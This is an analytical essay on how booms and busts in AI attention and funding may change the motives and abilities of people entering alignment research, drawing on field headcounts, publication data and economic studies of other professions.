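# How AI booms and busts shape who enters alignment research, and why

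## How a boom or bust can change who enters a field

Alignment research tries to make AI systems reliably pursue what their designers or users intend. It is part of AI safety, which also includes securing AI systems, testing them for dangerous abilities and writing policy about them. People use the two names loosely, and most counts of people in the field cover AI safety as a whole. Much of the early work was motivated by existential risk, the risk of human extinction or an equally irreversible catastrophe, and for years very few people did it. The field now has teams inside AI companies, government institutes, philanthropic funders and many training fellowships. The number of people who want to join depends heavily on whether AI in general is in a boom or a bust.

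A boom changes who enters a field in several ways at once. Some of these changes would bring in more people with a mission motive, meaning people who enter mainly to reduce harm from AI rather than for pay, prestige, curiosity or job security. It is also plausible, as many suspect, that people who entered alignment research after it became fashionable care more about the job and less about the problem than those who entered while it was obscure.

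A cohort is the people who entered the field in the same period. A boom cohort entered when attention, pay and openings were rising, and a bust cohort entered when they were low or falling. A selection effect is a difference between cohorts that arises because different people chose to enter or got in. A period effect changes everyone in the field at a given time, regardless of when they entered.

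### Attention and money

The best-known description of a technology boom is the consultancy Gartner's hype cycle. In this curve, a breakthrough attracts publicity, expectations climb to a peak, interest collapses as products disappoint, and a slow recovery leads to a plateau of ordinary use. Linden and Fenn (2003), in *Understanding Gartner's Hype Cycles*, presented it as a way to help companies decide when to adopt a technology. The hype cycle is weak as a theory. Dedehayir and Steinert (2016), in *The hype cycle model*, looked for the curve in Gartner's technology databases and found results that did not fit Gartner's reports. They suggested that researchers keep the idea of a peak, a disappointment and a recovery without necessarily keeping the model.

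The curve is also limited as a guide to who enters a field because it has only one vertical axis. Someone deciding whether to become an alignment researcher cares about at least two quantities, attention and funding, which can move separately. An attention boom adds applicants because more of the public and of other professions take an interest, while a funding boom brings more money and more jobs for those applicants.

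September 2026 brought an unusually clear boom in attention to AI risk. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from the AI company Anthropic and accused it and its rival OpenAI, where he had also worked, of gambling with people's lives. His post drew 159 million views, according to *The AI safety vibe shift* (Newton, 2026). *Anthropic Researcher’s Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes a surge of public attention to AI risk in the following days, which the heads of AI companies added to by calling for a slowdown. OpenAI was delaying its stock-market listing at the same time, as NPR reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down* (2026). None of these events created a research job by itself. A boom and a bust can also happen in the same month, as in November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared just after the collapse of FTX,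 a cryptocurrency exchange whose founders had been financing AI safety.

People who enter a field during a bust in that field alone could also be quite different from those who enter during a recession. When safety funding falls sharply while the rest of the economy is hiring, anyone who joins gives up a better option elsewhere, so those who join anyway probably have an unusual reason. In a recession the alternatives shrink too, and a one-year stipend may be the best offer a graduate has. Economists' findings about recession graduates in other occupations may therefore not apply to a bust in safety funding alone.

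### How many people work on AI safety

The most detailed headcount is *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), a post on the forum LessWrong. It estimates that the field had about 1,100 full-time equivalents in 2025 (two half-time researchers count as one), with 600 in technical work and 500 in policy, governance and advocacy. The same author's estimate for 2022 was 400, with 300 technical and 100 other. *How many people are working (directly) on reducing existential risk from AI?* (Hilton, 2023), written for the careers charity 80,000 Hours, also gives an estimate of 400 for January 2023, up from an earlier estimate of 300.

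The author listed 70 technical organisations and 49 others, then used judgement to estimate the number of staff at each from its team page, LinkedIn presence and published work. The estimated number of technical staff rises slowly from 2010 to 2020 and much faster afterwards, with a fitted growth rate of 21% a year.

The early part of that curve is unreliable. To estimate past years, the author gave every organisation its 2025 size in each year since its founding, so Google DeepMind contributes 30 safety researchers from 2010 onwards. A commenter who was around in 2015 remembered at most 30 people working on existential risk from AI, against roughly 50 in the model, and the author agreed that 50 was too high. True growth was therefore probably faster than 21%. The method is a bigger problem for studying busts, because the series shows only closures. It would miss a year in which nobody hired,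 or an organisation that halved its staff and then recovered. The technical list has three closures, all in 2024: the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's technical programme, Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and an alignment group at New York University.

The count also mostly leaves out researchers who spend part of their time on safety and those whose employers avoid the label. Another commenter noticed that the author's estimates for past years kept going up. In 2022 the estimate for technical researchers in 2016 was below 50, and by 2025 it was above 100. The commenter reasoned that if this happens because people get noticed years after they start, the present figure is probably too low by a factor of 1.5 to 2. That inference is a little too strong, since part of the revision came from the switch to constant organisation sizes, but the present figure does seem too low.

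Nobody appears to have repeated the 2025 headcount for 2026. The closest update is 80,000 Hours' *How AI could create the world’s biggest problems*, a page current in September 2026, which says 1,100 may be an undercount and estimates that "a few thousand" people focus on the most important risks from advanced AI. That is a wider category, so the gap between the two numbers does not measure a year's growth. In March, Olson (2026) guessed in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* that the safety staff of the leading companies might fit on one transatlantic flight. Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, a short summary of the column, gives the tally as about 373 people out of more than 11,000 at four companies, with no definition of a safety role. It also gives a figure of roughly 200 for OpenAI alone, compared with 25 in the 2025 headcount. Hiring explains at most some of that difference,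 and the rest must come from counting different people as safety staff.

Publications give a second measure. *Whose Safety?* (2026) classified papers accepted at a set of research conferences and found 34 on AI safety in 2020 (0.5% of the total) and 1,282 in 2025 (6.4%). Growth sped up between 2023 and 2024, when the number rose from 160 to 580. The share of papers on AI ethics stayed between 5% and 7% over the same six years, so the rise in safety papers was not just part of a general increase. Some of the new safety papers surely come from machine-learning researchers who changed topic, or changed the words in their abstracts, without changing jobs, since the number of papers grew eightfold from 2023 to 2025 and no headcount grew nearly as fast.

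Set beside the best-known releases, the figures look like this:

| Date | Release or event | Size of the field around that time |
|---|---|---|
| March 2016 | DeepMind's AlphaGo beats the Go champion Lee Sedol | 30 to 50 people (2015) |
| Mid-2020 | OpenAI's GPT-3, a language model that writes fluent text | 34 papers |
| November 2022 | ChatGPT | 400 people |
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | 160 papers |
| September 2024 | OpenAI's o1, trained to reason at length before answering | 580 papers |
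| January 2025 | DeepSeek's R1, a Chinese reasoning model with open weights | 1,100 people, 1,282 papers (whole year) |
| September 2026 | OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra; Coxon's resignation | "a few thousand" people, on a wider definition |

Organisations' founding dates suggest that the field began growing before ChatGPT's release. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* counts 604 technical staff as active in 2025. About 114 of them worked at organisations that existed before 2020, 247 at organisations founded from 2020 to 2022, and 243 at organisations founded since. Nearly all the organisations in the middle group were founded before ChatGPT's release. However, an organisation's founding date is a poor proxy for when its staff entered the field. Anthropic was founded in 2021 and may have hired most of its 40 listed researchers later, and people move from old organisations to new ones.

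Both measures also count everyone in the field at a given time rather than the people who joined in each period. If the 2022 and 2025 totals are comparable, at least 700 of the 1,100 people in the 2025 count were not in the field three years before, and more if anyone left in between. So most of the field belongs to the post-ChatGPT cohorts, unless the 2022 count missed a great many people. The totals don't show why people joined.

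### Ways a boom can change the intake

The most obvious way a boom or bust can change who enters a field is through pay and prestige. Suppose a person joins when *m* + *w* is greater than *o*, where *m* is how much they value the mission, *w* is what the job offers in pay and standing, and *o* is the value of their best alternative. If *o* is the same for everyone, the people who join are those with *m* above *o* − *w*. If *w* rises, this threshold falls, so the average *m* among joiners falls or at best stays level, whatever the distribution of *m* in the population. This happens even though nobody's motives have changed and everyone who would have joined before still wants to.

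That result depends on everyone having the same alternative, but in practice *o* varies a lot. A senior engineer with children and a mortgage may care a great deal about the problem and still be unable to live on a small grant. Better pay lets such people in, so a funding boom can add mission-motivated entrants who couldn't afford to join in the lean years. They will tend to be older and more experienced than the students who could afford to join early. Whether average motivation rises or falls depends on how many of them there are, which is an empirical question.

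A release can also change what people sincerely believe. The *m* in the formula depends partly on a judgement about facts. Someone who cares about other people's survival but thinks dangerous AI is a century away has little reason to work on it now. When a system does something they had thought impossible, they revise that judgement, even though they care about others no more than before. Newton gives an example of how much the reception of a warning depends on timing. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that he put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10%. Tens of millions of people saw it. He had been saying similar things for years, including in a 2022 talk, but in Newton's view AI felt less serious then.

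Someone who signs up for a course the week after reading such a post may be as sincere as someone persuaded by a philosophy paper in 2012, but the two probably differ in temperament. The person who moved in 2012 was willing to act on an abstract argument with no working system to point to, and may also have preferred more abstract research. The two could therefore choose different research even if their motives were the same. People in the field still treat an early start as a credential. For example, 80,000 Hours responds to the charge of following fashion by pointing out that it has argued since 2016 that AI poses a catastrophic risk.

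The field can also run out of people who have been interested for years and are waiting for an opening. If there were 400 of them and a quarter of those remaining joined each year, 100 would enter in year one, 75 in year two and 56 in year three. Later cohorts would contain fewer long-interested people even if attention and pay stayed the same. A funding boom speeds this up by opening places for all of them at once, so the first cohort after it starts could be the most committed. The drop in long-interested entrants would come a few years later, and an observer could easily blame it on whichever AI release was in the news.

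Programmes also become more selective when applications outnumber places, and the effect depends on what they select for. If they select for research skill, and skill is unrelated to motive, the people admitted will be more skilled than in quieter times, but the share motivated by the mission will be the same as among applicants. If they accept people with either strong skill or evident commitment, the two qualities will be negatively correlated among those admitted, even if they were unrelated among applicants. This happens because people weak on both are rejected, so the less committed people who get in are disproportionately the highly skilled ones. Insiders could then conclude that talented newcomers don't care about the mission, when the admissions rule produced the pattern.

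The last mechanism is push. People enter a field partly because the one they trained for looks worse than it did. The push usually comes from a recession or an industry's decline, but with AI it can come from the same technology that the entrant proposes to make safe. For instance, a mathematician or programmer may see a new model do the work they had planned to spend a career on. That person has lost some of *o* and has also seen vividly what AI can do, and could truthfully give both as motives.

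That overlap is the main difficulty in using model releases to explain why people enter the field. Within weeks, one striking model can raise pay and attention, change beliefs about risk, and make other professions look less promising. A jump in applications after a release could come from any of these changes. Periods when money and attention moved in different directions are more useful, because people who came for the salary should respond to the money, while people whose beliefs changed should respond to the news even when there are no jobs.

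### An invented example

The number of mission-motivated people who apply is weak evidence of how many get in. In a made-up example, 100 mission-motivated people and 50 others apply for 50 places before a boom. During the boom, 300 mission-motivated people and 1,900 others apply for 120 places.

Suppose selection ignores motive, so every applicant has the same chance. Before the boom, two thirds of applicants are mission-motivated, so on average they fill about 33 of the 50 places. In the boom, they make up 300 of the 2,200 applicants, a little under 14%, and fill about 16 of the 120 places. About half as many mission-motivated people get in, even though three times as many apply and the number of places has more than doubled.

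Now suppose selectors can detect the motive well enough to admit mission-motivated people at four times the rate of others. If the others' rate is *r*, then 300 × 4*r* + 1,900 × *r* = 120, so *r* is about 3.9% and the mission-motivated rate is about 15.5%. That gives 46 mission-motivated entrants, compared with 44 before the boom under the same rule.

| | Applicants | Places | Mission-motivated entrants, motive ignored | Mission-motivated entrants, admitted at four times the rate |
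|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 150 | 50 | 33 (67% of entrants) | 44 (89%) |
| Boom | 2,200 | 120 | 16 (14%) | 46 (39%) |

With good selection, then, the boom leaves the number of mission-motivated entrants about the same, but their share still falls by more than half. A longtime researcher who sees that most newcomers came for other reasons would be right about the share, but wrong to conclude that fewer committed people were entering. People often confuse these two complaints, which need different evidence.

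If selection ignores motive, 33 mission-motivated people enter in the quiet year. For the boom to bring in at least as many, selectors must admit mission-motivated applicants at about 2.4 times the rate of others. To keep their share of entrants at two thirds, the ratio must be nearly 13, which seems hard to achieve with an application form. Even at a ratio of four, selectors reject about 250 mission-motivated applicants.

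The example also shows why the type of boom matters. In a pure attention boom, where applications grow but places stay at 50, motive-blind selection admits about 7 mission-motivated people. In a pure funding boom, where places rise to 120 but the applicants are still the original 150, it admits 80 such people. Applicants' motives are the same in both calculations as in the earlier ones. The example cannot supply the real mix of motives among applicants or the real ratio at which selectors tell them apart, and the conclusion is very sensitive to both.

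### Why cohorts are hard to compare

If a survey of the field found that recent entrants care less about the mission than veterans do, that alone wouldn't show that the newer cohorts are different. The survey year equals the entry year plus the years served, so any two of these determine the third, and a steady trend in one can look like trends in the other two.

In an invented survey that scores mission motive out of ten, people who entered in 2018 score 7 in both 2022 and 2026, and people who entered in 2022 score 6 in 2026. One explanation is that each year's new cohort is a quarter of a point less motivated than the last, and nobody changes after entry. Another is that the cohorts were identical when they arrived, but motivation across the whole field falls by a quarter of a point each year, while each year of service adds a quarter of a point. For the 2018 entrants, these two effects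 cancel out between 2022 and 2026. The 2022 entrants have served as long by 2026 as the 2018 entrants had by 2022, but four more years of the field-wide fall put them at 6. Both explanations fit every score exactly. More surveys of the same kind would not show which is right, because the same trade-off works for any set of straight-line trends.

Separating the effects of entry year, length of service and survey year takes an assumption or a sudden event. A researcher might assume that length of service makes no difference, but that is probably false. It is better to compare people who entered shortly before a release with people who entered shortly after it, since the two groups have nearly the same length of service and have lived through nearly the same years. Application forms alone don't solve the problem. All applicants have zero years of service, so their year of entry is also the survey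 year, and a change in their answers could reflect either a new kind of applicant or a change of mood that affected everyone, including veterans. Telling these apart would require asking veterans the same questions at the same time.

Surveys of people now in the field also miss those who have left. Suppose 40 people entered in 2015, half of them mission-motivated, and ten years later 15 of the mission-motivated people and 5 of the others remain. In a 2025 survey, 75% of the remaining 2015 cohort would be mission-motivated, compared with 50% of the 2024 entrants, the same share the 2015 cohort started with. The apparent decline in mission-motivated entrants would be due entirely to departures from the older cohort. Researchers can avoid this problem by tracing everyone on old staff lists, but that takes far more effort than sending out a questionnaire.

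Departures could make the early cohorts look either more or less mission-motivated than they were at the start. The example assumes that the less committed leave first, as they might when better-paid work is available. But people also quit because they care. Newton remarks that Anthropic's sense of doom attracts talent and, less often, drives it away, and mentions a safety researcher there who left in February 2026 to study poetry after becoming distressed about the pace of AI. If enough early entrants left for reasons like that, the comparison would understate how mission-motivated their cohort was at the start.

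Asking people why they entered the field has its own problems. Most have several reasons and would struggle to rank them. People asked years later tend to give reasons that suit who they have become, and applicants are writing to someone who controls something they want. In the invented boom, suppose programmes reject anyone whose statement doesn't show concern about AI risk, and that 95% of mission-motivated applicants and 30% of the others write a convincing one. That leaves 285 mission-motivated applicants and 570 others, so a random draw for the 120 places yields 40 mission-motivated entrants. If advice on how to apply then spreads, as it does in any boom, until 60% of the others can write a convincing statement, the same process yields only 24, though nearly every entrant's statement would still express concern about AI risk.

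Taking a large pay cut, or working on the problem unpaid before any programme existed, is better evidence of someone's commitment to alignment than anything they say. But this evidence gets scarcer in a boom. When alignment offered almost no money or standing, joining required a sacrifice, and an observer could infer a good deal from it. Once the work pays well, a devoted entrant and an indifferent one may both accept the same offer, with no sacrifice to distinguish them.

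## What earlier booms did to other professions

There are much better records for some occupations than for alignment research. France has data on what software engineers earn fifteen years into their careers, Florida has annual test scores for its teachers' pupils, and academic economists publish under their own names. Economists have used such records to compare how people fared after entering a profession in a boom or a slump with how others fared after entering a few years earlier or later. The records rarely show why people took the job. The best evidence on that comes from experiments in which employers advertised the same job in different ways.

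### The dot-com boom

The closest parallel to a funding boom in AI is the late 1990s, when investors poured money into internet and telecoms companies. *Technology Boom, Labor Reallocation, and Human Capital Depreciation* (Hombert and Matray, 2019) follows skilled French workers who began their careers in information and communication technology (ICT) at that time. These workers were managers and professionals who took their first full-time job by the age of 30. French employers must report what they pay each employee, and the reports can be linked into career histories from 1994 to 2015 for the one worker in 24 born in October of an even-numbered year.

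Almost everyone the boom redirected was at the start of their career. The share of skilled entrants who started in ICT rose from 17% before the boom to 31% at its height, then fell to 19% afterwards, while the number of experienced workers in the sector stayed on its usual upward trend. The new entrants did well at first but badly later. Each figure in the table compares people who started in ICT with similar people who started in other sectors in the same years.

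| Year of first job | Pay gap at entry | Pay gap in 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| 1994–1996, before the boom | about zero | −6.2% |
| 1998–2001, during the boom | +4.6% | −6.2% |
| 2003–2005, after the bust | −2.2% | about zero |

The top row is the main evidence against attributing the middle row to weaker people who were drawn in by the boom and earned well only while employers were desperate. People who chose ICT in 1994 could hardly have been attracted by a boom that nobody expected, yet they had the same shortfall. An influx of weak workers should also have lowered the bottom of the wage growth distribution more than the top, but the shortfall was 10.5% at the 10th percentile and 12.1% at the 75th.

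Hombert and Matray concluded that the skills people learned during the boom had gone out of date. The wage shortfall was among people in technical jobs, while managers who started in ICT did as well as managers elsewhere. Layoffs explain little of it, since most of the lost wage growth occurred while people stayed with the same employer. The newest version of the paper, *Innovation Booms, Easy Financing, and Human Capital Accumulation* (Hombert and Matray, 2026), keeps this conclusion and adds that investors' money went disproportionately to the firms whose workers later lost the most productivity.

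The best study of a technology boom finds no drop in the quality of entrants, but it measures quality by earning power. In the 2019 paper's model, each worker has a productivity and, separately, some reluctance to work in the booming sector, for example because they dislike the work. Workers enter ICT when the extra pay they expect over a career outweighs that reluctance, so a rise in expected pay lowers the average entrant's liking for the work. The wage tests check only for a change in productivity, so they would not detect a boom cohort that was just as able as its predecessors but much less interested in computers.

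### Students and the computing cycle

American students followed the same boom and bust with a delay. The number of new computer-science majors at US research departments roughly halved between 2000 and 2007, with the decline lasting long after the stock market hit bottom. Undergraduate enrolment in the subject at the University of California did not fall again until 2025, according to GovTech's *CS Majors Decline at UC for First Time Since Early 2000s*.

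The fall in 2025 was national. The Computing Research Association's *Taulbee Survey 2025* reports that new enrolments in computer science fell by 12.9% for bachelor's degrees, 10.3% for master's degrees and 15% for doctorates. At the 83 departments that the association tracks for bachelor's degrees, 20,664 students began the major in 2025, down from 23,712 a year earlier but still 19% above 2020. The same departments awarded a record 32,266 bachelor's degrees even as their intake shrank, because the graduates had chosen their subject about four years before.

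It is less clear that students were losing interest in the field. The National Student Clearinghouse's *Computer Science Enrollment Is Cooling* notes that total US enrolment rose by 1.0% that autumn, so a smaller student population cannot be the cause. But when the Computing Research Association included neighbouring subjects such as computer engineering and information science, using a different set of departments, it found that new bachelor's majors had risen by 1.2%. San Diego was the only University of California campus where computer science kept growing, and the only one to have launched an AI major. Some students may therefore have chosen majors with different names without changing their plans much.

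The Computing Research Association counted 29,071 doctoral applications from abroad in 2025, up from 15,469 in 2022, and 6,419 domestic ones, up from 4,444, but fewer doctoral students started in 2025 than in 2024. One person can apply to many departments, so the number of applicants may have grown less than the number of applications. Even so, a lack of interest is an unlikely reason for the fall in new doctoral students. Places, funding and visas are more likely reasons, and the association mentions visa problems in explaining a 26% drop in total master's enrolment. Enrolment figures therefore depend on both how many people want to enter and how many can, and they don't record their motives.

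### People who enter during recessions

A second group of studies uses recessions, when most jobs become scarcer but a few stable occupations, such as teaching, keep hiring at nearly the usual rate. In *Weak Markets, Strong Teachers*, Nagler, Piopiunik and West (2019) studied almost 32,600 fourth- and fifth-grade teachers in Florida's public schools. They estimated a "value-added" score for each teacher, which measures how much better or worse pupils did in tests than their earlier results, backgrounds and schools would predict. They then compared teachers who entered the profession in a recession with those who entered at other times, holding years of experience constant.

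Teachers who entered during recessions were about 0.11 standard deviations better at raising maths scores than those who entered at other times, and about half that much better at raising reading scores. The average understates how unusual some of them were, because most would have become teachers anyway. If only a tenth of a recession cohort is there because of the recession, that tenth must be about one standard deviation better than the people it displaced to raise the average by 0.1. The weakest teachers were much the same in both groups, and the gap was widest near the top, at almost 0.2.

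The timing supports the idea that scarce alternatives caused the difference. Recessions one to three years before or after entry had no effect, and recessions at the ages when people choose or finish a degree had none either, with one exception. Unemployment at entry still predicted effectiveness after Nagler and colleagues removed all the recession cohorts. But the effect comes mostly from the more recent recessions, and teachers who entered from 1980 to 1982 were no better than average.

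Like any survey of people still in a field, the study also misses those who left early. Its scores begin in 2001–02, so a teacher who started in 1982 appears only if they stayed for two decades. Among teachers who started late enough for the study to record their departures, recession entrants who quit were better teachers than others who quit. If older recession entrants left in the same pattern, the gap between them and other teachers would have shrunk over time, which may be why the older recession cohorts look ordinary.

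Academic economists show the same tendency at the other end of the skill range. In *The Allocation of Talent*, Boehm and Watzinger (2010) studied 13,624 people who earned economics doctorates from the top 30 American universities between 1955 and 1994. They matched these people with their journal articles and with the change in unemployment when they applied and when they graduated. In their model, people choose academia when their academic skill is worth more than their business skill plus a term that rises in booms and falls in recessions. The number of doctoral places is fixed, so departments can be more selective when a recession brings more applicants.

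The model predicts that a smaller share of people who apply in a recession will stay in academia after graduating, but that those who stay will be better. Some apply only because businesses are hiring less, and they leave six years later, when business has recovered. The data fit this prediction. *Stable sectors may benefit from recessions by recruiting more talented workers* (Boehm and Watzinger, 2014) estimates that those who applied in a recession and stayed published 17% more than average. It also estimates that cohorts that graduated in a recession published 12% more per graduate over their first decade, with papers weighted by impact. The 2010 version gave higher figures of 24% and 20%, but those were projections for a downturn as severe as that of 2008. The journal version, *The Allocation of Talent over the Business Cycle* (Böhm and Watzinger, 2015), also found recession cohorts significantly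 more productive.

Neither study can distinguish ability from devotion. A teacher may get good results because she has a talent for explaining fractions or because she spends her evenings on lesson plans. Boehm and Watzinger acknowledge in a footnote that "academic skill" may include how much a person enjoys academic life.

### Falling alternatives and falling rewards

These results don't show that the people who entered alignment research in its lean years were the best. In the terms used earlier, a recession lowers *o* and a funding boom raises *w*, and both bring in people who are less attached to the work. In motive, a Florida teacher hired in the 1990 recession therefore resembles someone who joined alignment research when money was plentiful. Boehm and Watzinger make the same comparison, arguing that more science funding should, like a recession, attract more researchers, better ones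 or both, depending on whether the number of posts can grow.

A bust confined to one field has the opposite effect, so the people who still enter should be more interested in the work on average. They won't necessarily be more able, because able people usually have the best options elsewhere.

In the French data, people who started in ICT from 2003 to 2005 joined just after the sector had collapsed, while other sectors were still hiring. They accepted slightly lower pay than their peers elsewhere but had caught up by 2015. They may have been unusually talented people who loved the work too much to be put off. The comparison with the pre-boom cohort cannot rule this out, because it deals with selection into the boom. But in Hombert and Matray's model, a difference in innate ability affects pay by the same amount every year, so the cohort's gradual catch-up fits better with having learned newer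 skills. The evidence that the bust changed how many people entered is therefore much clearer than the evidence that it changed how able they were.

### Experiments on pay, careers and public spirit

Governments and charities have long worried that good pay attracts the wrong people to work that depends on caring about others. In *Losing Prosociality in the Quest for Talent?* (2020), Ashraf, Bandiera and colleagues tested this in Zambia, where the government was creating a civil-service post for health workers in remote villages. Until then, religious groups and charities had done much of this work, often with volunteers. The government wanted two workers for each of 167 communities in 48 districts. In half the districts, chosen at random, posters presented the job as the first step to becoming a nurse or clinical officer. In the other half, posters read "Want to serve your community?" and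 listed the good the work would do.

After being hired, everyone trained together for a year and learned the same facts about promotion. People who expect promotion may work harder whatever their character, but both groups now had the same prospects, so any remaining difference in performance had to come from who had applied and who had been chosen.

The career posters attracted applicants who were on average more talented but less concerned with other people's welfare. The people hired, however, were more talented and equally concerned with others' welfare. Compared with those recruited with the other poster, they made 29% more household visits and held twice as many community meetings. The share of young children who were underweight fell by 25% in the areas they served.

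In Ashraf and colleagues' explanation, talented people who apply for a modest village job must care about it a good deal, because they could earn more elsewhere. Suppose, with invented numbers, that concern for others is spread evenly from 0 to 1 in the population, and that people apply when their concern plus the job's career value exceeds their talent, which stands for what they could earn elsewhere. With a career value of zero, people with a talent of 0.9 apply only if their concern is above 0.9, so these applicants average 0.95. If the career value rises to 0.3, they apply if their concern is above 0.6, and the average falls to 0.8. But some people with a talent of 1.2, none of whom applied before, now apply too. They do so only if their concern is above 0.9, so they average 0.95, the same as applicants with a talent of 0.9 did before the rise.

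Offering a better career thus makes applicants less caring on average at any given level of talent, but the top of the applicant pool becomes more talented and no less caring. A panel that picks applicants at random therefore gets less caring recruits. Hiring the most talented applicants avoids this loss, and the Zambian panels put heavy weight on talent.

Two other experiments seem to conflict on whether higher pay deters prosocial applicants. *Strengthening State Capabilities* (Dal Bó, Finan and Rossi, 2013) randomly varied the advertised salary for civil-service jobs in Mexico between recruitment sites. Higher salaries attracted better-qualified candidates who were just as prosocial. *Financial Incentives as Signals* (Deserranno, 2019) varied how much candidates in Uganda expected to earn in a new health-promoter post, and higher expected earnings discouraged prosocial people from applying.

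The results differ partly because they measure different groups. The Ugandan result is about who applied, and the Zambian result for applicants was similar, since the career posters also made the average applicant less prosocial. The Zambian result differs for those hired, which depended on the panels. The Mexican result does conflict with the Ugandan one, because applicants there were no less prosocial.

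The rest probably depends on what applicants infer from the pay about an unfamiliar job. The Ugandan promoters were to give health advice and sell goods for a charity, a job nobody in their villages had done before. Deserranno found that candidates who expected higher earnings thought the work would do less for the community, so the most public-spirited lost interest. Applicants for civil-service jobs in Mexico can infer much less about the purpose of the work from the salary. If so, higher pay would drive out public-spirited applicants mainly when they are unsure of a job's purpose and judge it by the pay.

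The Zambian study also gives reason for caution about people's stated motives, because recruits' answers changed over time. On arrival at the training school, each recruit divided 50 beans among cards naming possible benefits of the job. This is better than a questionnaire because recruits could give more weight to one benefit only by giving less to another. Both groups put the most beans on serving the community, though recruits who had answered the career posters gave careers 38% more weight than the others did. Nearly two years later, after everyone had learned about promotion, this difference had disappeared. Those who had answered the community posters now put 27% more weight on careers than before and 15% less on service. A survey that began at the second date would have missed the initial difference between the groups.

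Conditions in rural Zambia were very different from those at an AI company. Just over half of the people qualified to apply were out of work or in unpaid work, and the posters changed how visible a career was without mentioning pay. By 2019, only 5 of the original 307 health workers had applied for the training that promotion requires, so the feared exodus of careerists had not happened.

### Bandwagons and generations

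Sociologists have studied booms in research and activism through interviews and documents, which are much better evidence of why people join than of how many would have joined anyway. In *The Molecular Biological Bandwagon in Cancer Research*, Joan Fujimura (1988) asked why so many laboratories took up the genetics of cancer in the 1980s. She defined a bandwagon as a large number of people and organisations committing their resources to one approach. She concluded that a theory of cancer genes and standard laboratory techniques for manipulating DNA had become available together, which gave scientists problems they could finish with the staff, equipment and grants within their reach. Researchers could take up the approach because it was practical, without first being converted to a new view of the disease.

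If alignment research grows in the same way, many people who enter during a boom will do so because someone has made the problems tractable. That motive is hard to classify as either mission or money. A scientist can care about cancer for twenty years and work on it only when an experiment is feasible. However, the people in Fujimura's account were mostly already scientists, and they changed topic without changing profession.

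In *Political Generations, Micro-Cohorts, and the Transformation of Social Movements* (1997), Nancy Whittier studied the radical women's movement in Columbus, Ohio, from the late 1960s onwards. She found that activists who joined even a year or two apart formed distinct "micro-cohorts". Conditions at the time each one joined shaped its idea of the movement's purpose, and it largely kept that idea as the movement changed. The movement changed partly because newcomers with different ideas replaced those who left.

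Whittier's claim is about what happens after people join. Two micro-cohorts made up of identical people could still come to differ because one learned its politics during mass protests and the other while the movement was in retreat. Someone thinking in terms of selection effects could easily mistake this for a difference in who was recruited. However, Whittier relied heavily on the memories of long-time participants, and people who stayed for decades probably had steadier convictions than those who drifted away.

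### What this predicts for alignment research

Together, the experiments suggest that better pay and clearer careers will make the average applicant to alignment research more able and less motivated by the mission. Whether the average entrant changes in the same way depends on how applicants are selected. The Zambian result is somewhat reassuring, because choosing the most able applicants also brought in people who cared about the work, but it relies on an assumption that may fail in AI. The health workers' pay did not depend on their ability, while their potential earnings elsewhere did, so the most able gave up the most by taking the job. A non-profit with a flat salary scale is in a similar position. But if an AI company pays its best safety researchers about what they could earn by making models more powerful, talented people give up nothing by choosing safety, and their talent is no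 longer a sign of commitment. Selecting for skill should therefore do more to bring in committed people at non-profits than at AI companies, a prediction that could be tested.

People who enter a profession because their alternatives are poor tend to leave when those alternatives improve, as the economists who had applied in recessions did. Disappointed recruits also tend to leave. Ashraf and colleagues cite Deserranno's finding that Ugandan health promoters who earned less than they had expected were 14 percentage points more likely to drop out within two years. If a funding boom ends abruptly, many of the people it attracted could therefore leave, and those who remain a few years later would look more devoted than the whole cohort was.

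The studies disagree about which age group responds most. In France the boom drew in new graduates but not experienced workers. In Florida the recession effect was stronger among people who started teaching after the median age of 28. Florida made switching easy by letting any graduate begin teaching on a temporary certificate after passing one exam. Short fellowships may make it similarly easy to switch into alignment research, in which case its booms would bring in more career-changers than the French example suggests.

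There are two larger reasons to doubt that any of this carries over. First, in all the quantitative studies, only the rewards or the alternatives changed (in Uganda, also what the pay implied about the job). A striking AI release can also change beliefs about the danger, and so bring in mission-motivated people alongside those who come for the salary. Second, an AI boom also raises pay for capabilities research, which makes AI systems more powerful and uses many of the same skills. If pay for that work rises as fast as pay for safety work, *w* and *o* go up together and the financial pull towards safety is no stronger. Neither the French engineers nor the Florida teachers were in a similar situation.

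The other difficulty is that the field is so small that cohorts of alignment researchers could differ by as much as those in the teaching data without anybody being able to measure it. Nagler and colleagues needed tens of thousands of teachers to establish a gap of about 0.1 standard deviations. By a standard calculation, a study with an 80% chance of detecting a gap that small between two cohorts needs nearly 1,600 people in each, more than the whole field of AI safety had in the 2025 headcount. Detecting a gap of a full standard deviation would take about 16 people in each.

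## Who entered before 2020, when alignment was unfashionable

So few people worked on alignment before 2020 that there are hardly any statistics about them. The evidence is mostly memoirs, old forum threads and one long survey, and it comes mainly from people who stayed in the field.

These were lean years for alignment but not for AI. In 2012 AlexNet, a neural network from Geoffrey Hinton's group in Toronto, won the leading image-recognition contest by a wide margin, and Google and Facebook soon hired some of the best-known AI professors. In the terms used earlier, *w* stayed low in alignment while *o* rose for anyone who could train a neural network.

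### The circle around the Singularity Institute

The oldest group formed around the Singularity Institute, a Californian charity that Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded in 2000. It became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. Yudkowsky recruited largely by writing. His essays on how to reason well were the core of LessWrong, and he also wrote *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a very long fan fiction. Some readers started with the story, moved on to the essays, and encountered the argument about AI only later.

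Ambition probably attracted people as well as fear of extinction. A charity evaluator who was sceptical of the institute in 2012 had the impression that its staff thought they might build human-level AI themselves, well before anyone else. That was a grander goal than preventing an accident, though nobody who joined for it was after a salary.

The group was still tiny in 2016. Helen Toner, who began working on AI policy in San Francisco around then and later joined OpenAI's board, called the community "really small" in *Helen Toner*, a 2025 interview on The Cognitive Revolution podcast. According to Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, just over fifty people from 25 institutions came to the 22-day series of talks and workshops it held with MIRI in Berkeley in 2016, and many of them had other jobs.

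AI companies had hardly started working on technical safety by the end of 2016. *Changes in Funding in the AI Safety Field* estimates that DeepMind then had 3 to 4 full-time-equivalent staff in technical safety, most of whom had just joined, and that this was probably the second-largest such group anywhere. The 2025 headcount's figure of 30 for DeepMind in 2016 is therefore far too high.

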